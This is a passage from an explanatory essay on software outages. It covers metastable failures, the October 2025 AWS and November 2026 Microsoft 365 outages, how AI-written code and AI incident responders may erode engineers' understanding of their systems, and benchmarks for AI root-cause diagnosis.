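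A record of how each incident ended can also mislead. The hypothetical shop outage and the Cloudflare outage would both count as ended by a generic mitigation, although the responders had to find the cause first. The shop's engineer spent 40 minutes on diagnosis before rolling back. Cloudflare's engineers restored most services by putting back an old file, but they needed about two hours to find out which file.

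Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year. Generic mitigations, such as rollbacks and restarts, end 80 of them in 30 minutes each. The other 20 last eight hours each because responders have to find the cause. The short incidents add up to 40 hours and the long ones to 160, so the short ones make up only 20% of the outage time. Halving the length of the long incidents would save 80 hours, twice as much as making every rollback and restart instantaneous.

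Generic mitigations are still useful in this example. Without them, the 80 short incidents might also have lasted eight hours each, and the company would have had 800 hours of outages instead of 200. The mitigations would then be preventing three quarters of the outage time, and understanding the cause would matter most for the rest. These figures are invented, but real recovery times are at least as uneven. The three longest of Sillito and Kutomi's 15 interview incidents accounted for most of the total recovery time.

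Even the right generic mitigation can take hours to carry out. In October 2025 a faulty configuration disrupted Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic to services on Azure. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that engineers blocked further configuration changes and began installing the "last known good" configuration at 17:40 UTC. They did this in phases to keep the system stable, and the outage ended shortly after midnight. More than six of the eight hours passed after the rollback began, and a faster diagnosis could not have shortened them.

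### Failures that a restart or rollback may not end

Some failures, which engineers call metastable, continue after their trigger is gone. Under the same load, the system can stay working or stay broken, and a brief disturbance is enough to move it from one state to the other.

Repeated requests are a common reason an outage continues after the original fault is gone. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, normally receives 800, and answers them in the order they arrive. The programs that send the requests give up after ten seconds and try each request up to three times. A fault then stops the service for a minute, and a long queue builds up. When the service resumes, it processes only requests whose senders have already given up. Every request fails, so the senders try each one three times, and the load rises to 2,400 a second. The queue keeps growing, even though the service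 could handle its normal load.

A restart would empty this queue, but the queue might refill at once if everyone who was waiting tried again. Responders could instead clear the queue, refuse two thirds of the requests so that the rest get answers in time, and then gradually accept more. They could do this without knowing the original fault, but they would have to recognise that the repeated requests were keeping the service down, and someone would need to have already built a way to refuse requests.

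Circular dependencies can make a restart harmful. Suppose a login service reads its settings from a database when it starts, and the database accepts connections only from programs that the login service has approved. Nobody notices the problem while engineers restart only one at a time. If both stop, neither can start until responders recognize the circular dependency and find a way to break it, perhaps by giving the login service a copy of its settings by hand.

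Faulty data can also stop a rollback from working, as the bad cache did in one of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents. If a release has been writing wrong prices to a shop's database all morning, the previous version will still charge those prices after the rollback. To correct the prices without losing the morning's orders, someone has to work out which entries are wrong.

Responders may also lose the tools they need to carry out a mitigation or see whether it worked. In one of the STELLA incidents, the failure of Apache disabled the monitoring tools. Customers can lose their view of an outage in the same way. In 2014 an update put Azure's storage servers into an infinite loop. Redmond Channel Partner (2014) reported that Microsoft had to restart the servers, which further delayed recovery, and that for three hours it could not update its status page for customers and used Twitter instead.

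### The AWS outage of October 2025

Several of these problems occurred together in the outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence in detail.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS records automatically. One program makes plans for which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently.

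Just before the outage, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan to DynamoDB's main directory entry, another Enactor had applied a much newer one. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its older one. The other Enactor then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use. This emptied the entry and left the records so inconsistent that no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to correct the records by hand.

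| Time (PDT) | Time since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | 0 h | DynamoDB's directory entry becomes empty |
| 12:38 am | 50 min | Engineers identify the directory records as the source |
| 1:15 am | 1 h 27 min | Temporary mitigations restore important internal tools |
| 2:25 am | 2 h 37 min | All directory records are back |
| 4:14 am | 4 h 26 min | Engineers limit new work and begin selective restarts in EC2 |
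| 5:28 am | 5 h 40 min | EC2 can start new machines again, with limits |
| 10:36 am | 10 h 48 min | New machines get their network settings without delay |
| 1:50 pm | 14 h 2 min | EC2 has fully recovered |
| 2:20 pm | 14 h 32 min | AWS counts the event as over |

The engineers found the source of the DynamoDB failure in 50 minutes, about 6% of the outage. They then had to repair some of their own tools before they could continue. By 2:25 they had restored the records, but more than four fifths of the outage remained.

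Most of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Machines that were already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones. The system that manages EC2's physical servers holds a lease on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It is a metastable failure because the management system still made no progress after DynamoDB recovered.

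AWS writes that the situation had "no established operational recovery procedure", so its engineers took care not to cause further problems. They tried several mitigations before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management system's machines at 4:14. This emptied the queues, and 74 minutes later every server had a lease again. The successful remedy combined two generic mitigations, load shedding and restarts. But the engineers took 109 minutes to find it and had to know enough about the leases and queues to judge that it was safe.

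Even if AWS had had a written procedure, it might not have helped much either. In *AutoTSG*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues examined more than 4,000 troubleshooting guides at Microsoft, matched to 17,000 incidents. They describe such guides as unstructured, scattered and often incomplete, so engineers still have to work out the steps themselves. A procedure is especially hard to write for a collapse nobody has seen before. AWS now plans to test how the lease system recovers, so its engineers may learn this before the next outage.

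EC2's recovery then caused problems in another system. The system that sends new machines their network settings had a large backlog, and the other system began using these machines before their settings had arrived, so they sometimes failed its health checks. It took them out of service, put them back when they passed the next check, and eventually became so overloaded that it removed healthy capacity as well. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers ended it at 9:36 by switching off the automatic removal. As in the incident where a safeguard removed every healthy machine, someone had to recognise that the machines were not at fault before the problem could be fixed.

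If the engineers had known from the start what was wrong with the directory, and at 2:25 how to clear the queues, they could have directly saved at most 159 minutes (50 and 109 respectively), or 18% of the outage. The total saving could have been larger, because the delay with the leases caused the backlog of network settings. Some of the damage lasted past AWS's official end time. Redshift, its service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but could not get new ones from EC2. As a result, some customers' databases were unavailable until 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

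### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, many organisations around the world lost access to their email for most of a day. The outage mainly affected Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses, but also Teams, Copilot and other Microsoft 365 products. In its final post-incident report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a latent defect in Windows that affected only a configuration used by Exchange Online. The company said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were responsible (Castro, 2026, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*).

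The defect entered the system in a July update to the gateway servers, which pass traffic between customers and Exchange Online. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the update caused contention for a lock inside Windows. A lock lets only one part of a program use something at a time, so other parts that need it have to wait. The waiting exhausted the servers' processors and memory.

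Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on its weaker machines, which usually fail first. This defect was worse on newer machines because they have more processor cores, and so more work competing for the lock. The laboratory's simulated traffic also differed from real traffic. The update ran worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble.

Three conditions then coincided: part of the gateway's capacity was out of service, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateway, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. In its preliminary report, Microsoft put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated issue, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. According to Microsoft, the service would have handled all three conditions at once if not for the defect.

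The Teams traffic moved at about 01:00 UTC on 12 November. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that scattered servers failed during the next 15 hours, but that Microsoft had little idea a larger problem was developing. As American offices got busy, the failures spread. Whenever a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to others that seemed healthy, and the extra load set off the defect there too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

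Moving traffic away from a failing machine, a standard generic mitigation, spread the failure in this outage. Bringing servers back did not work either, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again, much as in a metastable failure. Engineers also rolled back recent updates, which had no effect because the defect was months old. Google's handbook advises responders to ask what touched the system last, but here the most recent changes were the wrong place to look. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Microsoft's workplace software, said the usual rollbacks, gradual releases and feature switches "were unable to quickly revert the change".

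Microsoft fixed the problem with an update, written during the outage, that returned the affected part of Windows to the way it had worked before July. To write it, the engineers had to know which part of Windows was at fault. Microsoft realised it had a problem at about 16:30 UTC and began to release the update some 15 hours later. That time includes both finding the defect and preparing the update, so the diagnosis alone took less.

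365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, dates the disruption from 16:20 on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, or 23 hours and 50 minutes. Perfect knowledge of the defect could therefore have shortened it by somewhat less than two thirds. That is close to the upper limit for Cloudflare's outage, but with so few cases the similarity may well be a coincidence.

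Releasing the update and bringing the servers back took the remaining time, more than eight hours. Customers recovered at different times during this period. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, says in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his organisation's email began to arrive again at about 10:00, after nearly 18 hours.

Responders might have been able to use a generic mitigation much earlier if they had noticed that load was the common factor and had a controlled way to turn away a large share of the world's business email. The defect appeared only under heavy load, so refusing some of the traffic might have kept the servers running, even if nobody knew about the lock. Moving the Teams traffic back might also have helped early on, but perhaps not once a backlog had built up.

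Responders probably spent part of the 15 hours combining what each of them knew. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats and struggled to keep a shared picture of their hypotheses and decisions. In *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026), an executive compares the situation to a "fog of war". Diagnostic data was spread over several tracking systems. This fits Hochstein's view that the hardest incidents require people to combine partial knowledge, but better-organised data might also have saved time, even if no engineer had understood the system better.

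Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide outages within an hour, partly by using AI agents to help engineers diagnose them. Faster diagnosis alone would not achieve this. In November the company took more than eight hours to restore service after it had a remedy, so the outage would have lasted at least that long even if an AI had identified the lock in one minute. The memos also criticise how slowly the company could release an urgent correction to all its servers.

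### Rollbacks when many changes arrive at once

Microsoft could not return its gateway servers to their state in early July without undoing more than three months of other changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "intervening pull request problem" and expect the risk to grow as AI writes more code. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues or automatic checks examine before it is added.

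The number of changes lost in a rollback is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the time the fault goes unnoticed. A team that makes five changes a day and notices a fault after two days loses about ten. If AI quadruples the team's output, the team loses about 40. To still lose only ten, it would have to notice the fault within half a day. The problem is therefore small for faults that show up within minutes of a release and severe for latent ones like Microsoft's.

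The number of tests needed to find a faulty change grows much more slowly than the number of changes. If engineers halve the range of suspect versions with each test, ten changes require about four tests and 40 require about six. But the tests have to reproduce the failure, and Microsoft's laboratory tests had not, because they used the wrong hardware and unrealistic traffic. In such a case, engineers have to work out what conditions trigger the fault before they can search this way.

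Switching off the faulty feature is the quicker of the two alternatives that Papapanagiotou and colleagues prefer to a rollback. It takes seconds if the feature has a switch and responders know which one it is. If they don't know, they can turn off half the recent features at a time, so the switches are useful even without a diagnosis. Users would lose some features for a while, but most would prefer that to losing the service.

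Switches do not suit every change. Somebody has to keep the old code working alongside the new, and a correction deep inside an operating system is harder to put behind a switch than a new panel on a web page. Microsoft had feature switches, but they did not quickly undo the July change. Ten independent switches also allow 1,024 combinations of settings, and a team will have tested only a few. Sillito and Kutomi describe a rollback that produced an incompatible set of configurations, and switches could easily cause the same problem.

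A metastable failure is also hard to diagnose because it continues after responders turn off the feature that started it. When they see no improvement, they may conclude that the feature did not cause the failure, turn it back on and search elsewhere. They could avoid this by reducing the load before turning off each feature, but only if they suspected that the failure was sustaining itself.

The other alternative is for AI to write a fix during the outage, much as Microsoft's engineers wrote an update in November. This suits old faults, for which a rollback or a switch may not be available. But the fault still has to be diagnosed first, and the fix then has to reach the servers. If diagnosis takes six hours, writing the fix takes one, and releasing it takes eight, an AI that writes the fix in a minute shortens the 15-hour outage by less than 7%.

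A correction, like any new code, may also introduce faults, and there may be less time to look for them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think the usual waiting periods in a gradual release will become a bottleneck. They propose sensitive automatic checks on the live system that could judge a release much faster. They give no figures for how often Google's rollbacks already fail because of later changes, or how often AI-written corrections succeed.

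Faster checks can find faults that appear quickly, such as a crash at startup, but they can't make a fault appear sooner if it needs time or an unusual load to develop. The shop's payment program would probably have passed a thorough check in the first ten minutes after its release.

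## Do engineers lose understanding when AI writes the code and answers the alerts?

Outages like Microsoft's last until someone finds the fault, so they would do the most harm to a company whose engineers no longer understood its systems. Engineers may never form a good mental model of code that AI wrote for them, and those who once knew a program well may forget how it behaves, or miss how it has changed, once AI handles the routine incidents. Clear explanations and careful reviews might help engineers learn code they did not write, but will probably do little to stop knowledge from fading through lack of use.

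### Code that nobody on the team wrote

The classic argument that only a program's builders really understand it comes from the computer scientist Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

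Programmers know how each part of their program relates to the world outside, why it is the way it is, and how to change it without spoiling the design. Naur thought that they can never write all of this down. For example, the hypothetical shop's payment program might wait up to 30 seconds for a bank to reply. The code would contain the number 30, but perhaps only its author would know that the limit is that long because one bank is slow on Fridays.

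In one of the two cases Naur drew on, a group of programmers set out to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They had the full code, long design notes and personal advice from the original group. Even so, several of their proposals ignored features that the notes discussed at length, and would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this immediately. Other people later took over the compiler without the original group's advice, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer did any good.

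The other case is closer to incident response. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The company's fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, starting when it was still being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system for customers had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders easily solved.

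These are two anecdotes, and Naur does not report how long anyone took to find a fault. The fault-finders had also spent years dealing with faults at many sites, so their skill may have come as much from practice as from being there at the start.

Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they need to change it. He considered it impossible to recover the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to write a new program instead, much as Fowler now proposes to regenerate code. By this definition, an AI-designed system whose operators had never learned how it worked would be dead from the start. Responders can still restart a dead program, roll it back or move its traffic elsewhere, so Naur's argument applies mainly to repair and to outages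 that such generic mitigations do not end.

### What programmers learn when AI helps them

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much programmers learn from a task when AI helps with it. They recruited 52 people who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python package for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could also ask an AI assistant, which was able to write both programs correctly. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

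The people with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The people with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI programming tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

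The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people why a piece of code failed and were the part of the quiz most like diagnosis. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI did better because they had made more mistakes and corrected them alone. The group without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for the group with AI, and more of their errors involved how Trio works. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so the debugging result needs a further test.

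They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
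| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who repeatedly had the AI look for errors worked most like an engineer who leaves diagnosis to an AI responder. They scored lowest and took longest, but there were only four of them, and they may have relied on the AI because they were already struggling. The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took no longer. If the way they used the AI caused this, programmers can use AI and still learn most of what they would without it, with almost no extra time.

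Other trials also suggest that how people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. In another set of trials, of 1,222 people in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. People chose what to ask in these trials too, so more motivated learners may have asked better questions.

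Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they hand whole tasks to agents, because they would not have to think about what to ask. But the people in their experiment had no use for Trio afterwards, and an engineer who will be on call for a program has a much better reason to learn how it works.

### What the next programmer inherits

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied people who take over someone else's code. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professional programmers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without AI as they preferred. In the second phase, new participants each extended one of these programs, assigned at random, without AI.

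In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. Whether the first programmer had used AI made no significant difference to the second programmer's speed or the quality of the resulting code, so the AI users apparently saved time without leaving extra work for their successors.

Borg works at CodeScene, which makes the tool that scored the code's quality, but the speed result doesn't depend on that tool. A bigger problem is that many participants took breaks, and Borg and colleagues mostly had to use those participants' own estimates of how long they had worked. Errors in these estimates could hide a modest difference in speed. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when programmers still guided the AI closely and agents didn't yet commonly write large parts of a program.

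Borg and colleagues found no consistent sign that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, whereas Shen and Tamkin warn that programmers may lack the skill to debug it. Both can be right, because Shen and Tamkin tested the people who had produced the code, while Borg and colleagues tested strangers, who would have had to learn the code from scratch whether or not AI had helped write it. AI-assisted code may be just as easy for a stranger to read and still have no author who knows it well. During an outage, responders would then have no one like the colleague whom Etsy's engineers called about the blog.

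Nobody in either experiment had to diagnose a failure in a running service. A programmer can extend a feature without knowing how it behaves under heavy load or which other programs depend on it. Both experiments were also short, whereas a large system grows over years. Borg and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues on 806 software projects that adopted the AI programming tool Cursor. The projects then produced code much faster, but the code also became considerably more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checks. Many small additions may therefore add up to a system that is hard to follow, even if each one is easy to read.

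Senior engineering leaders surveyed by Undo said that 35% of their AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. They also said that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the survey, which Undo conducted in July and August 2026 among 300 leaders at large American and British companies with complex and critical software.

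Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The leaders were also estimating what other people understood, and Stokel-Walker gives no matching figure for code that people wrote. Few engineers would claim to fully understand all the human-written code in a large service either. In the same survey, 81% said that AI programming tools had contributed to an incident or outage at their company in the past six months. That figure counts a company with one brief incident the same as a company with fifty long ones, and it doesn't show whether poor understanding prolonged any of them.

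Code review may not make up for any understanding engineers lose when AI writes the code. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports on a survey by Sonar, which sells code review tools. Of the programmers who answered, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before adding it to a project.

### What a responder learns by approving a fix

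Engineers who know a system well can also lose that knowledge if they stop using it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the tasks that were too hard to automate. The operators then take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, so they get less practice even though they need more skill than before.

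Part of her argument concerns manual skill. A practised operator could bring an industrial process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments. Someone out of practice would make it swing above and below the target, and might not be able to tell whether the fault or their own clumsiness was causing the swings. Software responders mostly type commands, so this matters less to them.

Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply much better. People recall more easily what they use often, and operators learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. She expected them to understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Anthropic may be in a similar position. Malhotra's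 guide for Claude records how he investigates one type of fault, but a newcomer who relies on Claude may never have to develop such a method.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Nobody has that time in an emergency. An AI responder can partly make up for this by handing over a record of its investigation, as Google's does. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but these problems remained.

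Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running at Anthropic, raised the same worry in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk. He describes an engineer who approves a rollback after Claude has found the error and suggested the fix. The rollback works, and Palcuie asks what the engineer has learned. He calls this the learning problem and says he has not resolved it.

The engineer has learned which rollback ended this failure, which may help if the failure recurs. She has not practised choosing between several possible causes. She also has not tested an idea of her own and found it wrong, which is largely how the STELLA responders corrected their mental models. She could read about Claude's failed ideas in its record, but by Bainbridge's argument she would remember less of them than if she had tested them herself.

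Palcuie gives an example of what experience adds. Claude's servers store some intermediate results so that they do not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. When they lose this store, they suddenly have to redo a lot of work, and Palcuie's graphs show the number of requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Whenever he asks Claude about such a graph, it answers that demand has risen and the service needs more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. He recognises the pattern because he has seen many of these outages, but he thinks a new colleague would believe Claude. An engineer who had spent two years approving Claude's suggestions might too.

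AI also helps newcomers, who can be faster with it than an expert is without it, as long as the AI is right. When one of Claude's programs kept crashing, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training gave Claude the logs. Claude found the line of code where the crashes occurred before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the logs.

Engineers get much less practice at responding to incidents when AI handles most of them. Suppose a team of eight engineers has 200 incidents a year, and one engineer leads the response to each. Each engineer leads 25 a year, or about one every two weeks. If AI handles 90% of the incidents alone, 20 remain, and each engineer leads one about every five months. Those 20 would also tend to be the hardest, so engineers would have few easy ones to learn on.

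It is less clear how much easy incidents taught people about hard ones. Someone who has restarted the same program 50 times may have learned little beyond how to restart it. Practice made the students in the control-panel experiment quick at familiar faults, but the experiment did not show whether practice helped them with new ones.

Great Circle, a consultancy for incident management, argues that engineers learn from routine work what a healthy system looks like and what depends on what. Its example is software that automatically starts more copies of a program when a service is busy. This works so well that engineers stop thinking about how the service grows. One day the software starts so many copies that their requests overwhelm the database. The copies time out before they are ready, and the software restarts them. Responders then have to understand a process that none of them has had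 to think about for years. Great Circle still considers most automation of this kind worthwhile, because it saves so much work the rest of the time.

Palcuie also worries about incentives. On-call engineers have a strong reason to remove the cause of an alert, since it may otherwise wake them again. If AI answers the alert, they may leave the fault in place. He hopes instead that engineers with fewer alerts will have more time to prevent whole classes of failure. The outcome will depend a good deal on what managers ask engineers to do with that time.

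### How much understanding there was to lose

One reply is that nobody ever fully understood a large system, which is true and is what Woods' theorem predicts. Great Circle compares responders to firefighters, who regularly enter buildings they have never seen. Firefighters rely on general knowledge of how buildings stand and how fires spread, and software engineers can also learn general ways to investigate an unfamiliar program.

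But in a traditional company, somebody usually understood each part, even though nobody understood the whole. Suppose a failure involves three components, and for each one the responders have a 90% chance of reaching someone who knows it well. If these chances are independent, they can reach experts on all three 73% of the time. If the chance for each component drops to 60%, that figure falls to 22%. A moderate loss of knowledge about single components could therefore make failures that cross several of them much harder to diagnose. Firefighters also visit buildings in their district beforehand and keep plans for them, as Great Circle notes, so the comparison with them is less reassuring than it seems.

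Another reply is that engineers have always inherited code from people who had left. Borg and colleagues' study supports this, since its second programmers managed equally well with AI-assisted code. Naur would answer that newcomers learn a program properly only by working closely with people who already understand it. But newcomers can also learn by responding to failures. Palcuie was alone on call for much of Claude's system during his first three months, and describes this as a stressful but very effective way to learn it. The reply is therefore convincing if a company uses AI only to write its code or only to answer its alerts, but not if it uses AI for both, because newcomers then lose both the experienced colleagues and the practice.

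The most important reply is that AI can explain code whenever someone needs to understand it. The Dutch navy's experiment with a help facility suggests that people do not have to remember everything. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 66% of programmers who had used AI to explain existing code rated it very or extremely effective, but only 44% gave it that rating for debugging.

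This reply also weakens Naur's argument. He was writing about documents, which don't contain answers to questions their author did not foresee. An AI that has read all the code can answer new questions, defend its answers and suggest changes, which is much of what he meant by having a theory. But it can't look up a reason that nobody recorded, such as the bank that is slow on Fridays. In Palcuie's example, a company never tested its standby database, and Claude can't find out why unless somebody wrote it down. The reasons behind an AI-designed system might even be easier to recover than those behind a human-designed one, if the AI that wrote the code also stored them, though stored reasons can be wrong or out of date.

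One of Amazon's 2026 outages shows what can happen when an explanation is out of date. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents within a week, and that in one of them customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them.

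Amazon disputes much of this coverage and says that AI-written code caused none of the outages. It says that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread so far, and says it has updated its guidance. By this account, a wrong explanation of the system helped start the failure, but Amazon does not say whether it also made the outage last longer.

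### Keeping engineers in practice

Companies can try to replace the lost practice. The simplest way is a simulated outage, in which one engineer describes the symptoms of a failure and others say what they would check and do. Google calls its version the "Wheel of Misfortune". Great Circle suggests running one in the last ten minutes of a weekly meeting, which would take a team of eight about 67 working hours a year in total.

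The type of exercise affects what people learn. Bainbridge cites research by Duncan and Shepherd in which simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach people to detect faults that are recognisable from a still picture. For faults that show in how readings change over time, people need a simulator that changes too. Learning to recognise known faults also did not prepare operators for unknown ones, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and giving people problems that the trainer knows but they do not. The Dutch navy's course in structured troubleshooting is good evidence that such teaching can work, though naval equipment changes far less often than an online service.

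A team could use its own past incidents for these exercises, as Google does to test its AI agents. Engineers could work through each incident without seeing the AI's diagnosis, then compare it with their own. This would give them the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential without making customers wait.

Working without AI during a real incident is more realistic, but users wait longer if the engineer is slower than the AI. That might be acceptable for a slow internal tool, but hardly for a shop's payments. Bainbridge suggested that operators briefly control the process by hand in each shift, and Great Circle proposes that engineers release some software by hand at quiet times. It also recommends an exercise in which the AI tools are down. This would show a company whether the manual backup in its emergency plans exists in practice.

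A written exercise can include only the connections its author knows about. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a real system, or of a realistic copy, and watch what happens, so they can learn things about an AI-designed system that no person ever knew. If the company in the Logstash incident had stopped Logstash on purpose at a quiet time, its engineers would probably have found every command on the main server hanging. They would have known why and could have ended the test at once. Fault injection can also cause a real outage, so engineers need a quick way to stop it, and they see only the failures they think of causing.

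Reviewing designs takes less work but probably teaches less. Great Circle thinks that people who review AI-written code do come to understand it, but less deeply than if they had built it. An engineer who approves a design may learn what connects to what, which is the knowledge that helped most in Kieras's experiments, but she learns little about how the system behaves under load. She could learn more if she had to predict what would happen when each dependency failed, and her team then tested a few of the predictions by fault injection. The wrong predictions would show where her mental model needed correcting.

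Whether these measures are worthwhile depends on how much an outage costs. Suppose eight engineers spend half a day on fault injection four times a year, or 128 hours a year. If the team has four serious outages a year that last four hours each, and the exercises shorten them by 10%, users gain 1.6 hours of service. The exercises are then worthwhile if an hour of outage costs the company more than 80 hours of an engineer's time. A large online shop would lose far more than that, but the owner of a minor internal tool might not.

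The 10% is an assumption, and a single team could never confirm it from its own outages. The team could more easily measure performance in the exercises, for example by timing how long engineers take to diagnose an unfamiliar injected fault with and without AI. If the times without AI rose from year to year, the team would know before a real outage that it was losing knowledge.

Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Managers will also find the expense hardest to justify for these systems. If an AI responder has resolved every incident for a year, its team will seem to have little need for 128 hours of practice.

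## How well does AI diagnose unfamiliar failures?

A team could more safely skip that practice if its AI responder could diagnose failures that nobody had seen before. Researchers test this ability on recorded failures whose causes they already know. The newest models diagnose most cases correctly on some of these tests, but the tests give them information that responders in a real outage have to find themselves.

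### How researchers build and score the tests

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used test built from 335 failures in three working systems: a telecom database, a bank and an online market. For each failure, the AI gets the system's measurements, logs and traces, which record how requests passed from one program to another. It must then answer a question such as which component failed between 09:00 and 09:30, and why. For some questions, it must also give the time the fault began, to within a minute. An answer scores one point if every requested detail is right and zero otherwise.

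The failures come from the records of an annual competition, and many of those records were incomplete or wrong. Three engineers checked 412 of the recorded failures against the data and dropped 77, for reasons such as missing data or data that pointed to a different cause than the one recorded.

In January 2025, the best score on the leaderboard for Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) was 11.34%, or 38 of the 335 failures. Budichenko's conference slides, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, still quote this figure as a warning, but it came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about three times as high when Anthropic later tested it with the same agent program. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher score for GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's general programming agent, but only on the latest fifth of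 the failures.

Newer tests use different failures and scoring rules. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* consists of snapshots of failures in Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. The AI has to name every part responsible, and it apparently loses marks for naming parts that are not. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a best score of 47% in May, and the best is now 56.2%. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) screened 542 failures from eight public collections and chose 90 for a test called RCAtlas. In this test, the AI only has to put the faulty component first in its answer.

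| Test | What the AI must get right | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Every requested detail | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
| OpenRCA | Every requested detail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% |
| OpenRCA, latest fifth | Every requested detail | GPT-5.5 | 44.9% |
| ITBench-AA | Every responsible part | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% |
| RCAtlas | The faulty component | GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0% |

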